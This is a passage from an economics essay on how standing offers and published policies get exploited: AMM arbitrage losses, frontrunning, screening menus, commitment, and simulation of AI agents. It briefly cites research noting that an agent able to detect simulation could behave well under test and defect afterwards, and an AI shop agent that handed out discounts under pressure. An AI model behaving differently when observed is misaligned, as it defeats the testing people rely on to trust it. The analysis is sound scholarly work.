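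Now suppose the price of ether on ordinary exchanges rises by 5%, to $2,100, while the pool still offers it at $2,000. An arbitrageur buys from the pool until the pool's price reaches $2,100, which leaves the pool with 97.59 ether and $204,939. The arbitrageur has paid $4,939 for 2.41 ether and can sell it elsewhere for $5,061, making a profit of $122. If the price had fallen by 5%, the arbitrageur would have sold ether to the pool and made $128.

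Milionis and colleagues call this loss-versus-rebalancing. They compare the pool with an imaginary portfolio that makes the same ether trades at the same moments, but at the current market price. The difference is what the pool loses by trading at old prices, and it equals the arbitrageurs' profit.

For this type of pool, the loss follows a simple formula. Let *x* be the amount of ether, *P* its price and *V* the total value of the pool. Half of the value is always in ether, so *xP* = *V*/2. When the price rises by a small fraction *r*:

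1. The amount of ether in the pool is proportional to 1/√*P*, so it shrinks by a fraction of about *r*/2. Arbitrageurs buy *xr*/2.
2. The pool's price climbs from the old level to the new one as they buy, so on average they pay a price halfway between. They gain about *rP*/2 on each unit.
3. Their profit is (*xr*/2) × (*rP*/2) = *xPr*²/4 = *Vr*²/8.

The average of *r*² over a day is the square of the daily volatility, σ, which measures the typical size of a day's price change. The pool therefore loses σ²/8 of its value per day. If daily volatility is 5%, the loss is 0.05²/8 = 0.0003125, or about 3.1 basis points. For the $400,000 pool above, that is $125 a day, the average of $122 and $128. If volatility stayed at that level for a year, the losses would add up to about 11% of the pool's value.

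Because *r* is squared, a fall in price costs the pool as much as a rise of the same size. Doubling the volatility makes the loss four times as large, since the pool's price is then twice as far from the market price and arbitrageurs also trade twice as much. An arbitrageur only has to look up the current price on another exchange, which takes no secret knowledge or skill at forecasting. The Anthropic staff who tried to buy gold from the company's shop did the same.

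A later version of Uniswap lets depositors offer to trade only within a chosen range of prices. This makes the offer better for customers, because the same money supports larger trades near the current price. It also raises the depositors' rate of loss per dollar, which grows without limit as the range narrows.

Depositors can lose steadily to informed traders and still profit overall if enough other people pay to trade. Milionis and colleagues studied a large Uniswap pool of ether and digital dollars from August 2021 to July 2022. Depositors lost about 6% at an annual rate because ether fell, but fees exceeded loss-versus-rebalancing by about 8% a year. A depositor who could have hedged the risk of holding ether at no cost would have made money from an unchangeable policy that anyone could read. This is one pool in one year, and hedging does cost money.

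### The dispute over the benchmark

How much a pool loses depends on what one compares it with. People in the industry often compare it with holding the original assets, and they call the difference "impermanent loss" because it disappears if the price comes back. In the example, if ether returns from $2,100 to $2,000, the pool again has 100 ether and $200,000, so by this measure it has lost nothing. But the imaginary portfolio sold 2.41 ether at $2,100 and bought it back at $2,000, which leaves it $241 ahead of the pool. Arbitrageurs made that $241, $122 of it on the way up and $119 on the way down.

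Milionis and colleagues point out that impermanent loss also depends on the starting date, and that it combines what arbitrageurs take with the gain or loss from holding less ether. Their own measure counts only what arbitrageurs take. I think that is the right choice for measuring how much a standing policy gives away to informed traders.

Willetts and Harrington (2024), in *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing*, object that nobody can buy the imaginary portfolio, because real exchanges charge commissions and have spreads. They compared pools with a portfolio that pays these costs, using prices of bitcoin, ether and a digital dollar from 2021 to 2024 and 1,600 variations of a trading strategy. The pools often did better than the portfolio, except when the exchange's fees were very low. Willetts and Harrington work for QuantAMM, which develops pools of this kind.

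Their result is less surprising than it looks. In the formula above, the pool loses about half of the price change on each dollar it trades. If an exchange charges a commission of 0.1%, the pool is the cheaper way to trade after any price change under 0.2%, even if it charges no fees. Their comparison portfolio follows the same schedule of target holdings as the pool, so it pays commission on many small adjustments that a real investor could skip. Willetts and Harrington may well have shown that some investors should let arbitrageurs adjust their portfolios for them. The loss is still the same size, but it can be a reasonable price for that service.

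### Trading against pending transactions

The traders who use these pools have a similar problem. A blockchain transaction is an instruction that a user sends in advance, and it often waits in public view until a block producer adds it to the next block, a batch of transactions recorded together. The block producer also decides the order of the transactions. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a block producer can simulate what the waiting transactions will do and then insert its own just before one of them (frontrunning) or just after (backrunning). The resulting profit is usually called maximal extractable value.

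In the same pool of 100 ether and $200,000, ignoring fees, a user sends an instruction to spend $20,000 on ether and accept no less than 8.2 ether. Without interference, the user would get 9.09 ether. But a block producer sees the instruction and first spends $10,000 of its own, which buys 4.76 ether and pushes up the price. The user's order then goes through but buys only 8.28 ether. The block producer sells its 4.76 ether back to the pool for $11,941, making $1,941 in a single block without having to guess which way the price would move.

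The minimum of 8.2 ether limited the user's loss, as intended, but it also made the user's reservation price public. With a slightly larger first purchase, the block producer could have left the user with 8.2 ether and kept the rest.

Sun and colleagues, several of whom work for blockchain organisations, use such cases to criticise research on cooperation between AI agents. Letting agents simulate each other can encourage cooperation, as it does for Oesterheld's Fair Bots. But on a blockchain, the block producer can simulate the users as often as it likes, and they can't simulate it. The same problem comes up in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who can see both bids can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99. In both cases, the participants rely on someone who reads their commitments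 before carrying them out.

Milionis and colleagues note that arbitrageurs bid against one another to have their transactions placed first. Part of what they take from the pools therefore goes to whoever decides the order, which leaves the pools' depositors no better off.

### When informed traders help the dealer

Informed traders cost dealers money, but their orders also move prices toward the asset's true value, which can benefit a dealer who watches prices. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, simulated a market to see which effect is larger. Four types of market maker learned by trial and error how to set their quotes. The asset's true value moved at random, and the researchers varied the share of incoming orders that responded to that value.

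When only 1% of orders were informed, the market price drifted away from the true value for long stretches and then abruptly returned, which left market makers holding large positions at bad prices. When 95% were informed, the price usually stayed within one or two ticks (the smallest possible price steps) of the true value. Market makers also did better with more informed orders. In a calm market, their combined average final wealth was −1.18 with 1% informed orders, 4.49 with 5% and 14.92 with 90%. The pattern was less regular in a volatile market, where the total was −7.95 at 1%, 6.76 at 10%, 3.99 at 90% and 12.82 when every order was informed. The market makers' average spread had almost no relation to the share of informed orders, so they hadn't simply learned to charge more.

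An earlier model by Barucci and colleagues gave the opposite result, with more informed traders making market makers worse off. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin attribute the difference to how prices form. In the earlier model, the market maker sets quotes around an external reference price, so informed orders can't improve it, whereas in their own model the price comes from the trading itself.

The same trade-off appears in the Glosten and Milgrom example. If half of the traders are informed instead of a fifth, the opening spread is 20 instead of 8, but the dealer's estimate reaches about 118.5 once buyers outnumber sellers by three instead of eight.

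The 2026 result calls for some caution, however, because the simulation's "informed" orders are less selective than real arbitrageurs. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, if every trader is informed, the dealer has to quote 80 and 120 and trade stops. In the simulation, market makers do well in that situation. When the market price is correct, informed orders arrive just as often as uninformed ones, and they lean toward the profitable side only as the price moves away from the true value. So even in a fully informed market, many customers pay the spread and gain nothing, on trades that real arbitrageurs would not make.

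The simulation counts against the general claim that a dealer should want as few informed customers as possible, but it is much less reassuring for someone with a standing offer. Its market makers could change their quotes at 100 points in each run, which is how they benefited from more accurate prices. An agent that posts a price and leaves it there learns nothing from the market's improved accuracy, and having more informed traders makes it more likely that someone will notice when its price is wrong.

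## The case for designing the terms, from mechanism design

A dealer who loses money to informed traders can widen the spread, cancel faster or stop quoting. Mechanism design adds the option of keeping the offer open but setting its terms so that counterparties who know different things choose differently. The owner of the policy then doesn't have to find out beforehand what a counterparty knows, because the counterparty's choice reveals it.

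### Rules that make honesty pay

A rule is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by honestly reporting what only they know. One example is the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $90 to you. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Bidding $100 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $90 and $100, and then you pay more than the item is worth. Bidding $75 changes it only if that bid is between $75 and $90, and then you miss a good purchase. So you can't do better than bidding $90.

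In ordinary haggling, buyers and sellers can gain by misstating their reservation prices. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) discusses a game in which a buyer and a seller simultaneously name a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose each side's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own. A seller who would accept $40 should ask for more, because a higher ask raises the price whenever the deal still goes through. In equilibrium, sellers ask for two thirds of their reservation price plus $25, and buyers offer two thirds of theirs plus $8.33. If the seller would accept $40 and the buyer would pay $80, the seller asks for $51.67, the buyer offers $61.67, and they trade at $56.67.

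A trusted program could do the exaggerating for both sides. Each side privately tells the program its true reservation price, and the program calculates the price each would have named and splits the difference. The result is the same $56.67, but neither side has a reason to lie. If a seller with a reservation price of $40 could gain by telling the program $45, that seller could also have gained in the original game by bargaining like one with a reservation price of $45, and the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

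The same construction works for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, which is why the revelation principle holds. But it doesn't make the information free, because the honest seller still gets $56.67, the same as if they had exaggerated in person.

### A menu with two contracts

A designer can also learn what people know by offering them a choice of contracts, which economists call screening. Suppose an AI agent sells basic and full versions of a translation service, and neither costs anything extra to supply. Half of its customers are light users and half are heavy users, but the agent can't tell which are which.

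| | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a light user | $40 | $50 |
| Value to a heavy user | $60 | $100 |
| Price on the menu | $40 | $80 |

If the agent sold only the full version, it could charge everyone $50, or charge $100 and lose the light users. Either way, it would average $50 per customer. With the menu, light users buy the basic version because the full one costs $80 and is worth only $50 to them. Heavy users would come out $20 ahead with the basic version, so the agent can charge them at most $80 for the full one, which also leaves them $20 ahead. (A price of $79.99 would break the tie.) The agent now averages $60 per customer.

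The $20 is usually called an information rent, which heavy users get because they know something the agent doesn't. An agent that could recognise them would charge them $100. Some value is also lost because light users go without the full version, although it is worth $10 more to them and costs nothing to provide. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, find the same pattern when a central planner doesn't know how productive a factory is. Under the best pair of contracts, a productive factory makes the efficient amount and keeps a surplus, while an unproductive one makes too little and keeps no surplus.

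These buyers know what the service is worth to them, whereas a sniper knows what an item is worth to everyone. Screening can also help against snipers. In the worked example at the start, the item was worth 100 but might have risen to 120 or fallen to 80, and the seller needed a fixed price of 101.82 to break even. Suppose the seller also offers to sell at whatever the item proves to be worth the next day, plus 0.50. Uninformed buyers prefer this offer because they overpay by 0.50 on average instead of 1.82. Only informed buyers still want the fixed price, and only after a rise, so the seller can withdraw it, which leaves them no profit from what they know. This method works only if both sides can check the item's value later, which they can do for gold but mostly can't for a used car.

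### When both sides have private information

Myerson and Satterthwaite studied trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when the ranges of possible values overlap. They proved that no rule can make honesty the best choice, leave both sides free to walk away, work without outside money, and also secure every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

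The second-price auction suggests why. The rule can keep buyers honest by charging them the seller's reservation price, which their own report doesn't affect, and keep sellers honest by paying them the buyer's. But if those prices are $80 for the buyer and $40 for the seller, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $80, and someone else has to supply the missing $40, which is the entire gain from the trade. With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the shortfall averages $16.67 per meeting, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme can work with a smaller subsidy.

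Without a subsidy, the best possible rule in this example allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Splitting the difference achieves this. So a seller who would accept $40 and a buyer who would pay $60 fail to agree, although a price of $50 would suit both. The rule blocks 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the total gains, because the trades it blocks are the ones with the smallest gains. A broker who controls the market and wants to maximise profit would require a gap of $50, which blocks three quarters of the worthwhile trades. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could be in the same position.

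There are some ways around the theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to people no matter how much money they have, and shows that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible. This probably helps little with a company's routine purchases, where the assumption is nearly true. Larger markets are a more practical answer. The paper also cites earlier results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

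### Why the designer must keep its word

In the translation example, heavy users identify themselves by paying $80. Suppose the same customers return for a second and final month, and the agent remembers what each bought. It now offers the full version at $100 to those who chose it the first time and at $50 to those who chose the basic one. Heavy users who expect this will buy the basic version in the first month. They keep $20 that month and $50 the next, compared with $20 in total if they buy the full version in the first month.

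The agent can't fix this by changing its first-month prices. The full version would have to be at least $10 cheaper than the basic one to compensate heavy users for what they will lose later, but at least $10 more expensive to stop light users from buying it. The agent could instead sell the full version to everyone for $50 in the first month, learn nothing, and use the menu in the second. That would bring in $110 per customer, compared with $120 if the agent made a binding promise to ignore the first month's choices and offer the same menu in both months.

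In the ratchet effect, people hide good information because they expect others to use it against them. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, says that basing future targets on current performance is almost universal in economic planning. According to Freixas and colleagues, this practice leads firms to produce less than they could to avoid harder targets later.

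Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator that pays a firm in two periods without knowing how efficient it is. If the firm's efficiency can lie anywhere within a range, no first-period contract will get every type of firm to reveal itself, because a firm that pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is loses almost nothing in the first period and gains noticeably more in the second. A regulator that could commit in advance would do best to offer the same contract in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. An AI agent that keeps records of its customers and adjusts each customer's next offer does the opposite, and its principal might earn more by forbidding it to use those records.

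Even a change that both sides want can do harm. Once a light user has bought the basic version for $40, the agent could offer an upgrade for $10. The user would be no worse off and the agent $10 better off. But heavy users who expect the offer will also buy the basic version and upgrade, so everyone gets the full version for $50 and the agent's average falls from $60 to $50. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* makes the same point about a firm and its insurer. A later deal can benefit both and still undermine the incentives the original contract depended on.

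### Rules, discretion and delegation within bounds

Governments have this problem too. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that always does what seems best at the time can end up worse off than one bound by a rule. For example, it might declare that it will never pay for flood defences, to stop people building on a flood plain. But the builders know that once the houses are there, defending them may be the best thing to do. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on a greedy ruler or on citizens with conflicting goals.

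A strict rule takes no account of what its owner learns later, the same drawback that made trouble for dealers. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom a rule should leave. They consider a person who will be tempted to spend too much but will also learn, after making the rule, how badly they need the money. The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. If the distribution of possible needs meets a fairly mild condition, the person can choose freely above that minimum. If the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also forbids some intermediate amounts of saving.

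Amador and colleagues also apply the result to government spending, and it could apply to an AI purchasing agent. Suppose that true needs are equally likely to be any amount up to $100, and that the agent always wants to spend 25% more than its principal would. There is no reason to allow a request for $110, because it exceeds any true need. In a simple version of the model, the best limit is lower still, at $83.33. The agent reaches this limit whenever the true need is above $66.67, and needs in that range average $83.33, so the limit matches the average need in the cases where it applies. Below the limit, the agent overspends by 25%, which the principal accepts in order to use what the agent knows.

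### Two designs for AI agents

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an AI agent. Each principal fixes its agent's mandate before the agents receive any private information about what the product is worth, and can't easily override it afterwards. Under these mandates, the seller promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the value estimated by the seller's agent, and the buyer demands a certain share of the value estimated by the buyer's agent.

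Two agents with identical mandates can still fail to trade. Suppose both mandates give the buyer 20% of the value, but the seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and the buyer's agent estimates it at $90. The seller's agent then asks for $80, but the buyer's agent can pay at most $72. Proof that the seller's agent followed its mandate wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about the value.

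Before deciding, the buying agent can pay for evidence. Xie distinguishes evidence of what the seller's agent observed, which may justify a high price, from evidence that the agent obeyed its mandate, which can rule out overcharging. Neither proves what the product is worth. Evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the buying agent's decision. If the seller charges a different price for each possible observation, the price already reveals what its agent observed, as in screening.

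In one of Xie's numerical examples, the product is worth 1 or 3. The seller can let its agent target keen buyers or restrict it to prices that all buyers will accept, and the buyer can demand 25% of the value or only 5%. When the seller can't prove what its agent did, it lets the agent target keen buyers, and the buyer demands 25%. If proof is possible, the seller restricts the agent and the buyer settles for 5%. This raises the seller's payoff from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of providing the proof. The buyer gains too, because the two sides make trades they had been losing.

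However, the buyer's switch depends on a finely chosen number. Strict terms lower the buyer's payoff by 0.223, through the work of setting them up and good offers rejected by mistake. If this loss were below about 0.220, the buyer would be strict with or without proof, and if it were above about 0.228, the buyer would be lenient in both cases. Most of the seller's gain comes from the buyer's leniency. So the example shows that proof can soften both mandates, but gives little reason to expect that it usually will.

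In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) examine how to enforce such rules. Agents from different companies can already communicate through shared standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which covers how they find each other and exchange messages but not whether the bargaining is fair or efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao write the rules of a negotiation or auction as required message formats, and a program between the agents checks each message before passing it on. The program can reject an attempt to alter a sealed bid, for example, but it can't catch manipulation in ordinary language inside a valid message. Their auction format also lets the auctioneer see bids early, which allows the fake bids described above.

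The tests used two of Meta's Llama models, with 30 runs of each condition. In the bargaining task, two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. Splitting both goods evenly yields 75% of the greatest possible joint value. When the agents simply talked, the deals they reached averaged about 75% for one model and 76% for the other. With the formats and the checking program, the averages were 78% and 83%, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The formats accounted for most of the improvement, while the checking mainly made the results less variable.

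In a second-price auction, the item was worth 40, 65 and 90 to three bidders, and the one who valued it at 90 won every time. In that role, one language model bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs. The other bid 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a guarantee of honest bidding doesn't automatically carry over to language models. That is true, but incentive compatibility only makes honesty the best choice and can't ensure that every agent will find it. The mistakes cost the winner nothing here, since any bid above 65 would win at the same price if the others bid honestly. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may well behave differently.

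### What the designer has to know

The main objection to this approach is that the designer must know what kinds of counterparty there are, even if it can't tell them apart. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the item is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. But if there is any chance that the values lie anywhere else in those two ranges, no rule can secure them all.

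The translation menu is just as sensitive to errors. If the basic version is worth $65 to heavy users instead of the estimated $60, they gain $25 by buying it and only $20 by buying the full version. Everyone then buys the basic version, and the agent averages $40 per customer, less than it would have made without a menu. Cutting the price of the full version to $75 would guard against this error, but would cost the agent $2.50 per customer if the original estimate was right. The agent also needs to know roughly what share of customers are heavy users, because the menu beats a single price only when that share is between a quarter and two thirds. Xie's model likewise assumes that everyone knows how likely each value is and how accurate each agent's information is.

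This is a serious weakness because counterparties who exploit a standing policy often know a fact that its designer never considered, and a menu can't sort people by a fact that nobody built into it.

Simpler terms require the designer to know less. When both sides' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a fixed price of $50 captures 75% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 84% for the best possible rule. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half of the gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. To choose such a price, the designer needs to know roughly where the two medians are, but not the shape of either distribution. If the medians move, somebody has to notice and change the price.

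## Whether the harm comes from being predictable or from being out of date

Researchers in open-source game theory advise agents to publish their policies, while studies of financial markets show that standing offers lose money. Both can be right if publishing isn't what causes the losses. A counterparty who exploits an agent may know what the agent will do or that the facts have changed since the agent decided, and often knows both. Acting randomly can protect an agent that is too predictable, but it doesn't help if the agent's information is out of date.

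### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails and reveal them together. The first player wins $1 from the second if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. No outside facts matter, so a player can lose on average only by being predictable. If the second player is an agent that always shows heads, a first player who knows this will show heads and win every round.

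Suppose the agent flips its coin instead and shows whatever comes up. Even if it publishes this rule, a counterparty wins only half the time and averages zero. If the agent shows heads with probability *p*, a counterparty who always shows heads wins an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars a round, and one who always shows tails wins 1 − 2*p*. At 60% heads, the agent therefore loses an average of 20 cents a round to a counterparty who always shows heads. It avoids an average loss to either counterparty only at 50%.

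The agent can reveal its rule but must hide the result of each flip. The block producers described earlier, who read users' pending orders and traded ahead of them, profited from knowing a particular move in advance. Prices elsewhere hadn't changed, so the harm in that case came from being predictable.

### Why committing openly can't hurt a leader who chooses well

In matching pennies, an open policy can at best do as well as a secret one, but in other games it can do better. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example, shown here with the leader's payoff first.

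| | Follower plays up | Follower plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Leader plays right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives the leader a higher payoff than right whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader therefore plays left, the follower plays down, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to right and the follower can see this, the follower plays up and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to play left a third of the time and right otherwise. Up and down are then equally good for the follower, and if the follower plays up, the leader averages 2.33.

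A leader who can commit to a randomised strategy never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

1. Take any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, in which the leader plays *x* and the follower plays *y*.
2. Let the leader announce *x* in advance. The follower can still do no better than *y*, because in an equilibrium *y* is already a best response to *x*.
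3. If other responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one the leader likes best, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff.
4. The leader could also announce something better than *x*, so its best announcement earns at least as much.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir prove a more general version, which also covers equilibria where the players act on shared signals. The condition about ties is usually harmless. In the example, if the leader plays left 33% of the time instead of exactly a third, the follower strictly prefers up.

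The theorem is about the best policy a leader could announce. A bad policy, such as the Anthropic shop agent's habit of giving discounts to anyone who pressed it, can still lose money when people learn about it. The theorem's comparison is also with an equilibrium in which the follower already has correct expectations, so an agent can gain from secrecy for as long as its counterparties guess wrong. However, a rule that many people deal with every day is unlikely to stay secret for long.

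Publishing a rule is also different from publishing the private facts that go into it. In the split-the-difference game described earlier, sellers ask for $25 plus two thirds of their reservation price. A seller could publish that formula without losing anything, because buyers in equilibrium already expect it. But if a buyer learned that this seller's reservation price was $40, the buyer could work out that the seller will ask for $51.67 and offer that amount, lowering the price from $56.67 to $51.67.

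### What a leader gives up when the follower knows more

The proof still holds when the follower has private information. In equilibrium, the follower's choice is a best response to *x* whatever it has learned, and this remains true if the leader announces *x*. The leader's average payoff is again at least as high as before. Kraus and co-authors (2008) developed an algorithm for finding the best such commitment. Their example is a security patrol whose strategy a robber can observe over time. The patrol doesn't know which type of robber is watching, but it can still choose the policy that does best on average.

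A leader has no reason to hide its policy just because the follower is better informed. Committing to the policy harms the leader by preventing it from waiting to learn the facts itself.

For example, suppose an agent and a rival firm make the same product, and each unit earns *M* dollars minus one dollar for every unit the two firms make in total. *M* averages 120, and the rival learns its exact value before choosing how much to make. The table gives the agent's average profit when *M* varies a little and when it varies a lot. In each column, *M* takes one of two equally likely values.

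| What the agent does | *M* is 90 or 150 | *M* is 60 or 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at the same time as the rival, without knowing *M* | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Publicly commits to 60 units, without knowing *M* | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Waits to learn *M*, then chooses at the same time as the rival | $1,700 | $2,000 |

The first two rows illustrate the theorem. The agent knows less than its rival, but it gains $200 by committing because the rival makes fewer units in response. Waiting is worth one ninth of the variance of *M* (the average squared distance from 120), or $100 in the left column and $400 in the right. Commitment and waiting are equally good when the standard deviation of *M* (the square root of the variance) is about 42, or 35% of its average. Spencer and Brander (1992) reached a similar conclusion about competing firms in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, finding that a leader does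 better to give up its commitment if demand is volatile enough.

A simple rule follows. Let *G* be what the agent gains because others trust and plan around its policy, *p* the probability that the facts change before it can revise the policy, and *L* the extra loss if they do. Committing is worthwhile if

*G* > *p* × *L*.

The loss *L* must include adverse selection. In the worked example at the start, a seller offered an item at 101 and lost 0.45 per arrival, because half the arrivals knew when the item had risen to 120. If the seller could always charge 1 more than the current value, it would earn 0.50 per arrival. Compared with that, a fixed price costs the seller 0.95 per arrival, so it makes sense only if customers value a stable price enough to bring in more than 0.95.

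In this example, the whole 0.95 loss comes from the price being out of date. Hiding the price wouldn't recover it, because informed buyers who expected a price near 100 would still buy after a rise and stay away otherwise. Charging 100 or 102 at random wouldn't help either, because both prices are far below 120. Most losses on stale quotes have the same cause.

The size of the counterparty's information advantage also affects the choice. *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry* (Rasmusen and Yoon, 2010) models two firms deciding when to enter a new market. When one firm is only slightly better informed, moving first can be better because it may keep the other out. When the gap is larger, moving second can be better. The informed firm then delays to avoid revealing what it knows, and the uninformed firm delays to learn, so better information can make the outcome less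 efficient.

### When checking a policy costs money

So far the follower has seen the leader's policy perfectly and given up nothing to see it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight errors in the follower's observation can eliminate the leader's advantage. In the left-right game, suppose the follower expects the leader to play right, but its observation is wrong 1% of the time. If it observes left, it will assume an error and still play up. The leader can then switch to left and get 3, so the follower has no reason to expect right.

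According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment can also lose its value when the follower must pay a small cost to see what the leader has done. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do won't pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep its word. Kerschbamer replies that in real situations the follower usually has something to learn by checking, so the commitment keeps its value. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that this value returns when players sometimes make mistakes, as language models do.

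An agent that can rule out some actions but can't commit to a single one faces a different risk. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that for some sets of options, such an agent can end up with less than it would get with no commitment at all.

Kovařík and colleagues study the cost of checking in a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers to manage the money with an AI assistant. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble keeps all $150,000. Alice expects Bobble to cheat, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

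Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would skip the simulation and trust it, which would tempt Bobble to cheat. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues find, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble.

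Neither Alice nor Bobble can gain by changing strategy. Bobble makes $25,000 by cooperating, and by cheating it makes $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average. The simulation saves Alice from losing $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays. Her average gain is $16,250.

If the simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, Bobble cheats *c*% of the time and Alice gains 25 − 1.25*c* thousand on average. Her gain disappears when the cost reaches $20,000. As long as she gains anything, lowering the cost makes Bobble cheat less but doesn't change how often Alice runs the simulation, because the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent depends only on Bobble's payoffs. There is also a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without running the simulation.

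### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides if it takes few enough resources and the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. In other games, the results are mixed.

- If one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In matching pennies, someone who can simulate the agent's actual move wins every round.
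- The left-right game can go the other way. When the follower can see what the leader will do, the leader can commit to right, and the follower's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The follower can be worse off even if looking is free and nobody forces it to look.
- Both players can lose. Suppose two people could start a successful business together, after which one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, the first won't agree to the business at all.

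In some games, both players benefit from simulation only if it is neither free nor too expensive. If it is too expensive, the simulated player takes advantage of the simulator, and if it is free, the simulator takes advantage of the simulated player. Kovařík and colleagues also show that there is probably no efficient general method for telling whether simulation will help, so a company deciding whether to let counterparties test its purchasing agent would have to study its own situation.

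Their model also requires that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from a real interaction. An agent that could tell would behave well in the simulation and defect afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues expect this condition to become harder to meet as AI agents become more capable.

### A policy that others can read but not predict

In the 2023 model, a simulation reveals the agent's exact move, even if the agent chooses by flipping a coin. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), it reveals only the odds of each move. If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, for example, knowing those odds doesn't help an opponent beat it.

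This protects the agent in games of conflict, but it can destroy trust. In the new version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000, but if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to learn the odds that the robot will cooperate.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, and Alice would still lend to it after checking. The same reasoning takes him down to 83.3%, where her average profit is zero:

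(5/6) × 20,000 − (1/6) × 100,000 = 0.

If Alice checks, she has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to lend, so the cost doesn't affect that decision. But she can see in advance that checking will never earn back its cost, so she doesn't check. Bob would cheat if she trusted him, so again there is no deal. The policy fails here, even though counterparties can read it perfectly, because its owner can adjust it until reading it isn't worth the cost.

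A middle option can restore the deal. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, so that she and Bob each make $10,000 if it cooperates and she loses $25,000 to Bob if it doesn't. If the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, she prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob than full trust. Bob therefore usually sends a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time, which leaves Alice some profit. In this example, he sends one that always defects 8% of the time, which gives her a reason to check. Alice makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

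According to Kovařík and colleagues, learning the odds can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Learning the odds never makes both sides better off if the simulated agent sees the other player's move before choosing its own, as when a seller takes payment before deciding whether to deliver. But it solves the password problem, since Alice can learn that Bob picks his passwords at random without learning the password.

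### Commitment races

The theorem about commitment assumes one leader and one follower. When both sides can commit, each wants to lead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

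How often two committed agents clash depends on the demands they can make. If two agents are dividing $100, each might commit to demanding either $90 or $10 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand $90, they get nothing, and if both demand $10, they split the money evenly. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each demands $90 with probability 0.8. They therefore clash 64% of the time and average $18 each, compared with the $50 each would get if both demanded $10. If the choice is between $60 and $40 instead, they clash 4% of the time and average $48 each.

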